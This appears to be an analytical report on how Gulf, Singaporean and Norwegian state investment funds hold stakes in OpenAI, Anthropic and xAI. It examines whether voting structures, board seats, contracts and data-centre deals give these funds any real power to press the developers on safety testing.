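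Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster, is the campus's flagship project. G42 is developing the whole campus with OpenAI, Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and SoftBank, and Hancock puts the cost at around $30 billion. The first Nvidia chips arrived in May 2026, a year after the announcement, and the partners expected to switch on the first 200 megawatts before the end of the year. According to a later headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the United States relaxed its chip restrictions on the UAE after the country's support in the conflict with Iran. If that support was the reason, the UAE's access to chips depends partly on its military ties with the United States.

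OpenAI is thus G42's partner in Abu Dhabi, while MGX, which G42 helped to found, is one of OpenAI's shareholders. MGX's purchase of Aligned also serves the UAE's promise to finance data centres in America, whatever MGX's reasons for buying it. This link is looser than Humain's, and MGX might have invested in OpenAI without any campus, since it had already bought in before the two governments announced their partnership. But the same man chairs both MGX and G42, so we can hardly assume that either decides without considering the other.

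MGX's stake in Anthropic fits the pattern less well. Anthropic appears to have no equivalent data centre in Abu Dhabi. It had at first refused Gulf money, and in 2025 it had defended strict controls on chip exports (The National, 2026), the opposite of what the UAE wanted from Washington. A state buying only political support would have had little reason to choose Anthropic, but an investor expecting the company's value to more than triple did very well from the stake.

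### What have the funds said about safety?

MGX made its clearest statement on safety when it joined Anthropic's $65 billion round in May 2026. In a social media post, it said it was excited to support Anthropic's "continued investment in safety and interpretability research". Interpretability is the study of how an AI model arrives at its answers. The post then mentioned more computing capacity for Claude, Anthropic's model, and the growth of its products.

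MGX's mention of safety research is better than silence, since an investor who thought such research a waste of money would be unlikely to advertise it. But Darasha's report on Qatar's part in the round lists the same three uses of the money in the same order, so MGX was probably repeating Anthropic's description. Two of the three uses would make Anthropic grow faster. In the post, MGX doesn't say how much should go to safety research, or what Anthropic should do if that research found a danger.

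MGX's Al Idrissi also spoke about responsibility in more general terms in October 2026, saying that humanity's ability to use AI responsibly would determine how fast it progressed and how much it achieved. This treats responsibility as a means to faster progress. The remark could equally be a polite phrase in a press statement or a sincere argument for safety, because an accident that frightened the public might set AI back for years.

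The published accounts of MGX's three board meetings up to October 2026 contain nothing about any developer's safety tests. In February, according to Sharjah24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX first board meeting of 2026* (2026), Tahnoon pointed to evidence of growing revenue and productivity, and the directors reviewed the Anthropic and xAI purchases. In May they discussed OpenAI's "growth trajectory", and in October they noted rising revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic. These are short notices written for publication, and the directors may have discussed dangerous capabilities without reporting it. But MGX did publicise safety research at Anthropic and made no similar remark in its notices on OpenAI and xAI, where an owner worried about catastrophe should also want precautions.

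MGX does not appear to have published any safety conditions on its investments. The terms of its deals are private, as are those of Qatar's, Oman's and Saudi Arabia's, so any of these funds could have asked for independent tests, or for access to the results, without outsiders knowing.

G42 has gone further than MGX, which it co-founded. In May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul. The companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The pledge covers G42's own models and doesn't oblige MGX to ask anything of other developers. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also signed it, so MGX could ask all three how they are keeping the same promise G42 made, without inventing a standard or favouring one developer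 over another.

The security conditions on the chip licences also reduce some risks, because they make it harder to divert the chips to a country or company that the United States doesn't trust. But Washington imposed these conditions on the Gulf companies, and it could do so because it controls access to chips they need. The Gulf funds are in a similar position with AI developers, who need their money.

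### Oil, power or profit?

Gulf governments explain these investments partly as a way to depend less on oil. They may want savings that keep their value if the oil price falls, or industries at home that can replace oil as a source of income and jobs.

Shares in American AI developers serve the first aim, but a broad global portfolio like Norway's would serve it better. A state that puts billions into three developers and the data centres they rely on swaps one concentrated risk for another, although it is still diversifying as long as AI is a modest part of its total wealth. Abu Dhabi also owns large funds with broad portfolios. Diversification therefore explains why Gulf states buy foreign shares, but not why they buy so much AI.

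The second aim is closer to national strategy. Saudi Arabia wants AI to contribute 12 percent of its economic output by the end of the decade, and the UAE has a higher target. A stake in xAI does not add to that output by itself, but a local data centre running xAI's models might. 杨 reports that the war with Iran could slow AI construction in the Gulf and so give the funds more reason to invest abroad. Iranian missiles could hit a data centre in Abu Dhabi, a risk the funds avoid by holding stakes in American companies instead.

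The argument that these investors are buying national capability and influence rests on who created them and what they say their purpose is. Akin Gump's *Ruler of Abu Dhabi Chairs MGX’s 2024 Year-End Board Meeting* (2024) reports that Tahnoon reiterated the UAE's commitment to leadership in future technologies at MGX's meeting in December 2024. Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s year-end board meeting for 2025* (2025) reports that a year later he highlighted MGX's progress in building "intelligence hubs" in the UAE, the United States and Europe. Fitzgerald reported that, when Anthropic listed, an Emirati delegation was in the United States to deepen its engagement with American companies.

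The shares give MGX little formal power at Anthropic. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one share held by the founders' company carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, so a fund with 1.6 percent of the capital would have about 0.8 percent of the votes. A trust also elects most of the directors. If the UAE is buying influence, that influence must come mainly from being a large and willing source of money, or from its value to Washington. A state earns the second kind of influence by helping AI develop faster. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, whom Hancock quotes, writes that the Gulf's appetite for scale and speed gives Washington "an external accelerator".

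The third reading is that these funds simply want to make money, and the evidence for this is good in the case of MGX's Anthropic stake. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026), MGX led the February round alongside private investors such as D.E. Shaw and Founders Fund. The round valued Anthropic at $380 billion, compared with $1.27 trillion at the close in November. All of these investors bought at the same published valuation, so there is no sign that MGX paid extra for a political benefit, though it could have had a private side agreement. MGX's spokesperson stressed that buying over several rounds had kept its average price attractive. In October, MGX also talked about returning cash to investors, which seems more typical of a private equity firm than a ministry.

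A fund can invest for both profit and strategy. In May 2026, Al Idrissi described MGX's aims as adding long-term value to the global AI ecosystem and helping to enable a better future for all, which would fit either motive. Returns from a successful investment can help a state pay for data centres, and having data centres makes it a more welcome investor. The motive probably varies by deal. Strategy seems to have mattered most in Humain's purchase of xAI shares, and returns in MGX's purchase of Anthropic shares, with OpenAI somewhere in between. Qatar, Oman and Kuwait have published too little about their AI stakes to classify them with confidence.

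The differences between these motives matter less for systemic AI risk than one might expect. A fund that wants returns before its investors ask for their money back and a state that wants a data centre running by 2027 would both prefer the next model to be released on schedule.

### Would owning three rivals make MGX cautious?

By one argument, however, MGX could be a universal owner on a small scale, with the AI industry in place of the whole economy. It owns part of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so it gains little when one of them takes customers from another. If they cut corners on safety to beat one another, MGX bears part of the resulting harm but gains nothing from the race.

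In an invented example, three developers are each worth $1 trillion, and a fund owns 1.6 percent of each. The fund also has $24 billion spread across the rest of the market, which is worth $120 trillion, so it owns 0.02 percent of the rest. A risky early release would add $500 billion to one developer's value, of which $400 billion would come from the other two. If the release went wrong, the rest of the market would lose a tenth of its value, or $12 trillion.

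A fund that owned only the first developer would gain $8 billion from the release. A fund that owned all three would gain only $1.6 billion, because losses on the other two would offset most of its gain on the first. In a catastrophe, either fund would lose $2.4 billion on its other holdings. A catastrophe could also lead governments to restrict AI. If the restrictions halved the value of all three developers, the first fund would lose another $8 billion and the second another $24 billion. The table shows how likely the catastrophe must be before each fund should oppose the release.

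| The fund owns | If only the rest of the market suffers | If AI developers also lose half their value |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | Never | 77 percent |
| All three | 67 percent | 6 percent |

Owning all three rivals makes an investor much more cautious, but only if it also fears a backlash. Without a backlash, it would accept a 60 percent chance of disaster, because it owns so little of what the disaster would destroy. With a backlash, its threshold falls to 6 percent. An index fund with the same share of every company would object at about 0.8 percent, as in the earlier example. So MGX may have a financial reason to prevent accidents that would discredit AI, but a much weaker one to prevent damage that the public wouldn't blame on AI.

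MGX's investment chief sees its three AI developers as distinct, according to Semafor, with OpenAI strongest among consumers, Anthropic among businesses and xAI in robotics. But all three compete to build the most capable general-purpose model, which gives them a reason to race that they would mostly lack if they served separate markets. MGX therefore has a race it could try to restrain. However, the three also compete with Google, Meta and Chinese developers. MGX would lose money if its developers lost business to those companies, so it would want them to slow down only if the others did too.

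Owning data centres further weakens the fund's motive to discourage a race, because developers spend much of the money a race costs them on computing capacity. If the three developers spent an extra $100 billion on computing capacity, a fund with 1.6 percent of each would bear $1.6 billion of the cost. It would still gain overall if its share of the extra profit at its data centres exceeded $1.6 billion.

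Abu Dhabi as a whole has a stronger reason for caution than MGX does, because the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and Mubadala own so much besides AI. Al Mubarak, who has to consider Mubadala's whole portfolio, could make the case for caution to MGX's board. MGX's outside investors could too, since a pension fund among them has other holdings to protect. Neither appears to have done so publicly.

MGX's conduct so far doesn't suggest that it wants a slower race. In the first five months of 2026 it joined four funding rounds that raised a total of $237 billion for the three rivals, and much of that money pays for the computing capacity they use to compete. It could have asked for the same precaution in every round, such as outside testing before each major release. A developer worried about falling behind would then have known that at least two of its competitors had received the same request.

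## Can a direct stake let a state fund change what an AI developer does?

A fund that buys a stake directly can ask for a safety condition before it pays, but no state investor appears to have published one for its stake in Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI. Anthropic is the best documented of the three because of its stock market filing. Its share structure gives outside investors almost no formal power, so a state fund probably had its best chance to influence the company in the funding rounds before it listed in November 2026.

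### Which state investors could have asked?

Singapore's GIC had one of the best opportunities to influence an AI developer. Bloomberg Law reports that it led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026 with the American investment firm Coatue. A lead investor usually negotiates the price and main terms, which the other investors accept. In Anthropic's $65 billion round in May, GIC was one of six co-leaders behind four lead investors, according to TechNode Global.

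By October, GIC had invested more than $4.5 billion in Anthropic and owned about 1 percent of it, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). The stake was worth roughly $15 billion at the listing, which valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion (AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering*, 2026). Before the listing, roughly 300 investors had put in more than $130 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger*), of which GIC had supplied only about 3.5 percent. If GIC had insisted on terms that Anthropic disliked, the company could probably have found another buyer.

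Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, also took part in the May round. Canada's Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan joined GIC and Qatar's fund in the $13 billion round of September 2025, according to AsianInvestor's *News Hub*. The sizes of these two stakes do not seem to be public. The Danish pension fund PKA also invested early, and B.T.'s *Anthropics børsdebut udløser milliardgevinst til pensionskasse* (2026) reports that the listing brought PKA a billion-kroner gain.

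A stake like GIC's weakens a universal owner's motive for caution. GIC doesn't publish its total assets, but suppose it owns 0.3 percent of all other listed companies. Its share of Anthropic would then be more than three times its share of the companies that a catastrophe might damage. In the first example of a risky release, its threshold for opposing the release would rise from 4.2 to about 14 percent.

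### Six ways to influence a developer

An investor can influence a developer through votes, board seats, inside information, side agreements, the supply of computing capacity, and the prospect of more money. The table lists what is public about each.

| Source of influence | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI (part of SpaceX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | The founders' company has 50.1 percent on most matters | A non-profit foundation appoints the directors | Musk has more than 80 percent |
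| Board seats | One for a partner at the venture firm Spark Capital; none known for a state fund | A non-voting observer for Microsoft until 2024; none known for a state fund | None known for a state fund |
| Inside information | An investors' rights agreement | Terms private | Terms private |
| Side agreements | Suppliers' contracts partly public; none known with a state fund | None known with a state fund | None known with a state fund, apart from Humain's data centre partnership |
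| Data centres | Mainly from American companies | G42 is developing Stargate UAE | Humain plans a 500-megawatt site |
| Future money | Can sell shares to the public | Still relies on private investors | SpaceX can sell shares to the public |

Private agreements could fill several of these gaps. But the public evidence at all three companies suggests that a state fund can't change what the developer does through its votes, because someone else controls the board.

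### What are GIC's votes worth?

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of Anthropic shares. Only Class A was for sale in the listing.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9 percent of the general vote between them | Yes |
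| F | One share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote elects the other three. If every Class A shareholder except the founders backed a proposal for independent tests before each release, the founders could still defeat it with their single Class F share. Anthropic warns in its filing that Class A holders generally "will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

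GIC's share of the general vote is probably around 0.75 percent. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund hold about a third of the company in Class N shares, which don't count in that vote. Class A therefore makes up at most two-thirds of the company, so a 1 percent stake in the whole company is about 1.5 percent of Class A. The founders' extra votes then cut GIC's voting power roughly in half.

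Class A holders would have more influence in two circumstances. First, if most of the co-founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders, who would then decide the result. The founders would still have a large say, because they own about 240 million Class A shares each and roughly a tenth of the company together. Second, the Class F share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days. Class A holders would then elect three directors, but the trust would still elect four.

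The trustees choose their own successors, and no investor appoints them. Anthropic describes them as financially disinterested and says in its filing that the trust is meant to help the company balance its duties to shareholders and the public. At the time of the filing, one of the five seats was empty, and the trustees included Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, doubts that the trust is an AI safety body, though he thinks it looks like a good governance body. By his reading, the founders and employees together can also overrule it.

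This structure has an advantage for a fund that wants caution, because shareholders who want faster releases, whether hedge funds or a state with data centres to fill, can't vote out the trust's directors either. A universal owner might even prefer trustees with no money at stake to a board that other investors elect, though it would have to persuade people who don't need its vote.

State investors may have had one chance to bargain over the founders' special share. Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve it before the listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. An investor could have voted no or asked for something in return, such as a public commitment to outside testing. How GIC and the other state funds voted isn't public, but New York City's comptroller, whose funds had far less money in the company,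 publicly objected to weakened shareholder rights.

Investors may accept such arrangements because they have often made money from them. Lichtenberg cites research by the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies listed since 1980 with more than one class of shares beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not have caused these returns, since founders of the most promising companies can most easily demand it. But the returns make a fund less likely to refuse to invest over voting rights.

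### Board seats and inside information

Early investors used to have a much more direct say in a company's decisions. When Facebook listed in 2012, the venture firm Accel owned 11.4 percent of it and one of Accel's partners sat on the board. Benchmark owned 11 percent of Uber and also had a board seat. Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital joined Anthropic's board after Spark led a funding round in 2023, when many other firms had turned the company down. State funds mostly invested later, bought smaller percentages and had far more competition for the shares.

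American rules on foreign investment also give state funds a reason to remain passive. A government committee can review even a small foreign stake in a company with critical technology if the investor gets a board or observer seat, non-public technical information, or a say in decisions about that technology. A fund would want these rights to check a developer's safety tests, but asking for them could lead to a long review or make the fund look like a foreign government interfering.

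Owning stakes in rival developers is another obstacle, because a developer might reasonably hesitate to show unpublished test results to a fund like MGX, which also owns part of two of its competitors. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, at least 95 investors have put money into both Anthropic and OpenAI, which venture capitalists once considered a conflict of interest. Sound Ventures, one of the first to do so, got permission from both chief executives.

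Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic's IPO filing includes an investors' rights agreement. Such agreements usually entitle larger investors to financial statements, though these rights often end when a company lists. The agreements seldom cover dangerous capabilities. An investor that wanted to know whether a model could help someone make a virus would need to negotiate for that information separately.

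A state fund could also ask the developer to let an expert inspect it on the fund's behalf. Anthropic has promised METR, the non-profit evaluator, the same access as an employee, which is probably far more than any shareholder has. A state fund could require similar access, and a published summary of the results, as a condition of investing in each developer. The fund and other investors would then learn something useful about the danger without seeing commercial secrets.

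### Could a fund write safety into a contract?

Anthropic's suppliers have shown that investors can attach detailed conditions to their money. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. AMD, a chip maker, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic received AMD's chips and put them to use. That total includes the $2.5 billion worth AMD bought when Anthropic listed. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of rent for computing equipment. The notes carry 9 percent interest normally and 13 percent during a "breach period" under the contract.

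A state fund could use the same technique for safety. For example, GIC could have paid $1 billion at once and another $500 million after an independent evaluator had tested Anthropic's next model. The second payment would have to depend on the test taking place, not on the model passing, or Anthropic would have a reason to choose an easy test. GIC could also have asked for a right to sell its shares back at a set price if the company abandoned a stated safeguard. This right would be expensive for the company, so it would be hard to get, but GIC could have enforced it without a majority of votes.

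The suppliers' contracts reward growth, because the money becomes available as Anthropic installs more chips or earns more revenue. If the company delayed a model for six months of testing, it might miss a revenue target and lose financing it had counted on. Its spending commitments also create pressure against delay, because the payments continue while a delayed model earns nothing. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and Zinner puts the amount due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 at $70.7 billion.

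Zinner adds that the contract rights don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Similarly, even if a state fund such as GIC or MGX had a side agreement, we would need to know its terms, and whether the fund had ever threatened to use it, before crediting the fund with influence.

A state would gain more power over a developer by supplying computing capacity than by owning 1 percent of its shares, because the developer can't train or run its models without that capacity. The Baker Institute (2026) describes how natural resources and the capital they generate are making the Gulf a major centre of AI infrastructure. A provider such as Humain or G42 could promise not to penalise a developer for leaving capacity idle while investigating a dangerous model. This would remove one cost of being cautious, but no such clause has been made public.

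States have less power to influence Anthropic by offering it data centres. In May 2026, Anthropic announced agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and five from Google and Broadcom, and for access to chips at SpaceX's Colossus sites. Gulf investors own part of SpaceX, but Musk controls it. If one state offered Anthropic a data centre with strict safety conditions, the company could turn to its American suppliers instead.

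### The memo about Gulf money

Anthropic's chief executive has acknowledged that investors can gain influence without any contract. Semafor reports that the company at first ruled out Gulf money on national security and moral grounds, then changed course. But *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) notes that entities associated with Gulf states had already invested when executives were ruling out Saudi Arabia.

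On 20 July 2025, Dario Amodei told employees in an internal message that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He had earlier argued that democracies needed to set the terms on which powerful AI was introduced. In the message, he conceded that the investments would enrich "dictators" and said he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on", according to the leaked text quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

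Amodei's main reason was competition. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and wrote that without this money it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". Anthropic has long maintained that a safety-minded company should be among the leaders, so that it can study the most capable models and influence how others build them. If that is right, refusing the money could make AI more dangerous by leaving the lead to less careful developers. But every developer can use this argument to justify raising more money and moving faster.

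Amodei also worried about soft power. A company that hopes for an investor's money in the next round finds it harder to refuse what the investor wants. Suppose a developer expects $5 billion from a state fund next spring, and a proposal to restrict chip exports to that state comes up for debate this winter. The developer may stay silent even though nobody at the fund has asked it to. Outsiders would see only a company that didn't comment, so this kind of influence is almost impossible to detect.

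Qatar's fund invested within two months of the memo, and MGX co-led a funding round the following February. There is no public evidence that either fund has changed a decision at Anthropic. Amodei's concern is still informative, because he knows better than outsiders what negotiating with such investors is like, and admitting the risk had no obvious benefit for his company.

An investor could also use this soft power to improve safety. A developer that expected GIC to ask about its tests before each funding round would have a reason to run good ones. But this influence is limited, because Anthropic wanted Gulf money to keep up with its rivals, and a condition that made it fall behind would defeat that purpose. According to Mowshowitz, the filing shows that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. A fund could therefore realistically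 ask one developer for better testing, but it would have to ask all developers for a long delay.

The prospect of future investment also has less influence on a developer once it is rich. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing. Anthropic estimates that it will keep about $117 billion from the listing and a simultaneous private share sale. The total, about $248 billion, is three and a half times what its contracts require it to pay in the 12 months after September. Its total commitments are much larger, so it may eventually need more, but it can now sell new shares to thousands of investors who will make no demands of it.

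OpenAI is different because it is still private. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that it has raised more than $180 billion from roughly 230 investors and may list in 2027. MGX or another state fund would have a better chance of attaching a safety condition to its money in any funding round before that listing than after it.

### What has GIC asked for?

GIC's published reasons for investing are mostly commercial. When GIC led Anthropic's February funding round, its head of technology investment, Chris Emanuel, praised the company's "thoughtful approach to AI development" and expressed confidence in its leaders and technical depth. Choo Yong Cheen, GIC's head of private equity, called Anthropic the clear leader in AI for businesses and said it was "setting a new standard for safety, performance, and scale". He expected this to drive the company's long-term success.

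Choo's remark treats safety as a reason to expect good returns. That is reasonable, since a bank or hospital may pay more for a model it can trust. On this view, GIC would support precautions that customers value, such as protection against data leaks. It would have much less reason to support precautions that benefit people who will never buy anything from Anthropic. Choo didn't say what GIC would do if Anthropic's standards slipped.

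GIC, Temasek and Ontario Teachers do not appear to have published any safety conditions or expectations for Anthropic. They may have asked questions in private, as careful investors usually do before spending billions of dollars. GIC may also have chosen Anthropic partly because it thought the company was safer than its rivals. If enough investors did that, safer developers could raise money more cheaply. A fund would send a clearer signal if it explained that it had turned down another developer because of weak safeguards.

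GIC has since also become a business partner of Anthropic. In May 2026, it announced that it was joining Anthropic in launching a company to help businesses use AI (GIC, 2026). The new company's engineers are to work closely with Anthropic's research and product teams and help customers deploy AI "at the speed and scale that their competitive positions require". After Anthropic listed on Nasdaq, GIC told The Business Times that its partnership extended beyond financial backing (Chong, 2026, *‘IPO and beyond’: GIC to stay invested in Anthropic following Nasdaq debut*).

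This partnership could bring GIC useful information, because engineers who install Claude at a hospital or a port operator may notice failures that Anthropic's own tests missed. The partnership also gives GIC another reason to want new models released on time, since a services company earns more when customers are adopting new products.

A minority state investor in GIC's position can't elect a director to Anthropic's board, pass a proposal or stop a release. It can ask for a meeting, which the company will probably grant. It can criticise the company in public, which might embarrass Anthropic more than it would most developers because Anthropic presents itself as more careful than its rivals. It can also sell its stake, but the company would keep the money the fund invested. A fund would have real bargaining power before it invested, if the developer badly needed its money and other investors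 were willing to set the same conditions.

### What changes when a developer lists?

Once a developer is on the stock market, index funds buy its shares without negotiating anything. In September, Gullström (2026) told Swedish savers in *Historiens största notering värd 19 000 miljarder kommer landa i din globalfond* that Anthropic would end up in their ordinary global funds. Indexes normally change at scheduled reviews, but many index providers admit very large newcomers sooner. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted in June that SpaceX would be the first to show how new inclusion rules work in practice.

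Funds can end up owning an AI company very soon after it lists. The GPFG owned SpaceX shares by the end of the month in which SpaceX listed. Anthropic joined Direxion's Trillions exchange-traded fund less than two weeks after the company listed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Joins Direxion’s Trillions ETF* (2026). Bloomberg noted that Anthropic's market value had exceeded that of the 500th company in Bloomberg's broad American share index for five trading days in a row. An investor that wanted to study Anthropic's safety record before buying would have had to do most of the work before the listing.

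If the GPFG buys its usual 1.2 or 1.3 percent of the tradable shares, it will own about $1 billion of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic sold to the public, which is about 0.07 percent of the company and 0.05 percent of the general vote. The holding will probably grow. Early investors usually agree not to sell for some months after a listing, and as they sell, more shares become tradable and index funds have to buy them. Shares can thus pass from funds that could negotiate with Anthropic to funds that never had the chance.

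A listing also makes it easier for shareholders to enforce Anthropic's obligations as a public benefit corporation. This legal form requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. That requirement weakens the usual objection that directors may not give up profit to protect outsiders.

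Delaware law lets shareholders sue if the directors of such a company fail to strike that balance. At a private company, those who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the shares, so before the listing GIC would have needed other shareholders to join it. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, so the GPFG or a medium-sized pension fund could sue alone. However, courts give directors wide discretion and would probably not second-guess an informed decision to release a model.

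Norwegians argued about these listings in June 2026, before the first of them took place. Gullestad (2026), in *Varsler at KI-bobla vil sprekke*, reported that Audun Myhra Bergwitz, an adviser at the campaign group Attac, wanted the Oil Fund to think carefully before buying shares in the American AI companies. Bergwitz feared that an AI bubble would burst and sharply reduce the fund's value. Two days later, Nag and Gjerde described Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, as unworried by that prospect. The debate does not seem to have dealt much with whether the fund should ask the newly listed developers for precautions, given that it would own shares in them anyway.

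The question became more pressing on 18 November, when a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week. Anthropic also set its share price on 18 November, above its original target range, and sold about 19 percent more shares than planned, so the statement did not noticeably reduce demand.

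It isn't clear whether any state-backed fund responded. GIC announced two days later that it would stay invested, so the statement evidently didn't persuade it to leave. While Norway's suspension of ethical exclusions lasts, the GPFG could stay out only on financial grounds, even if its managers agreed with the signatories.
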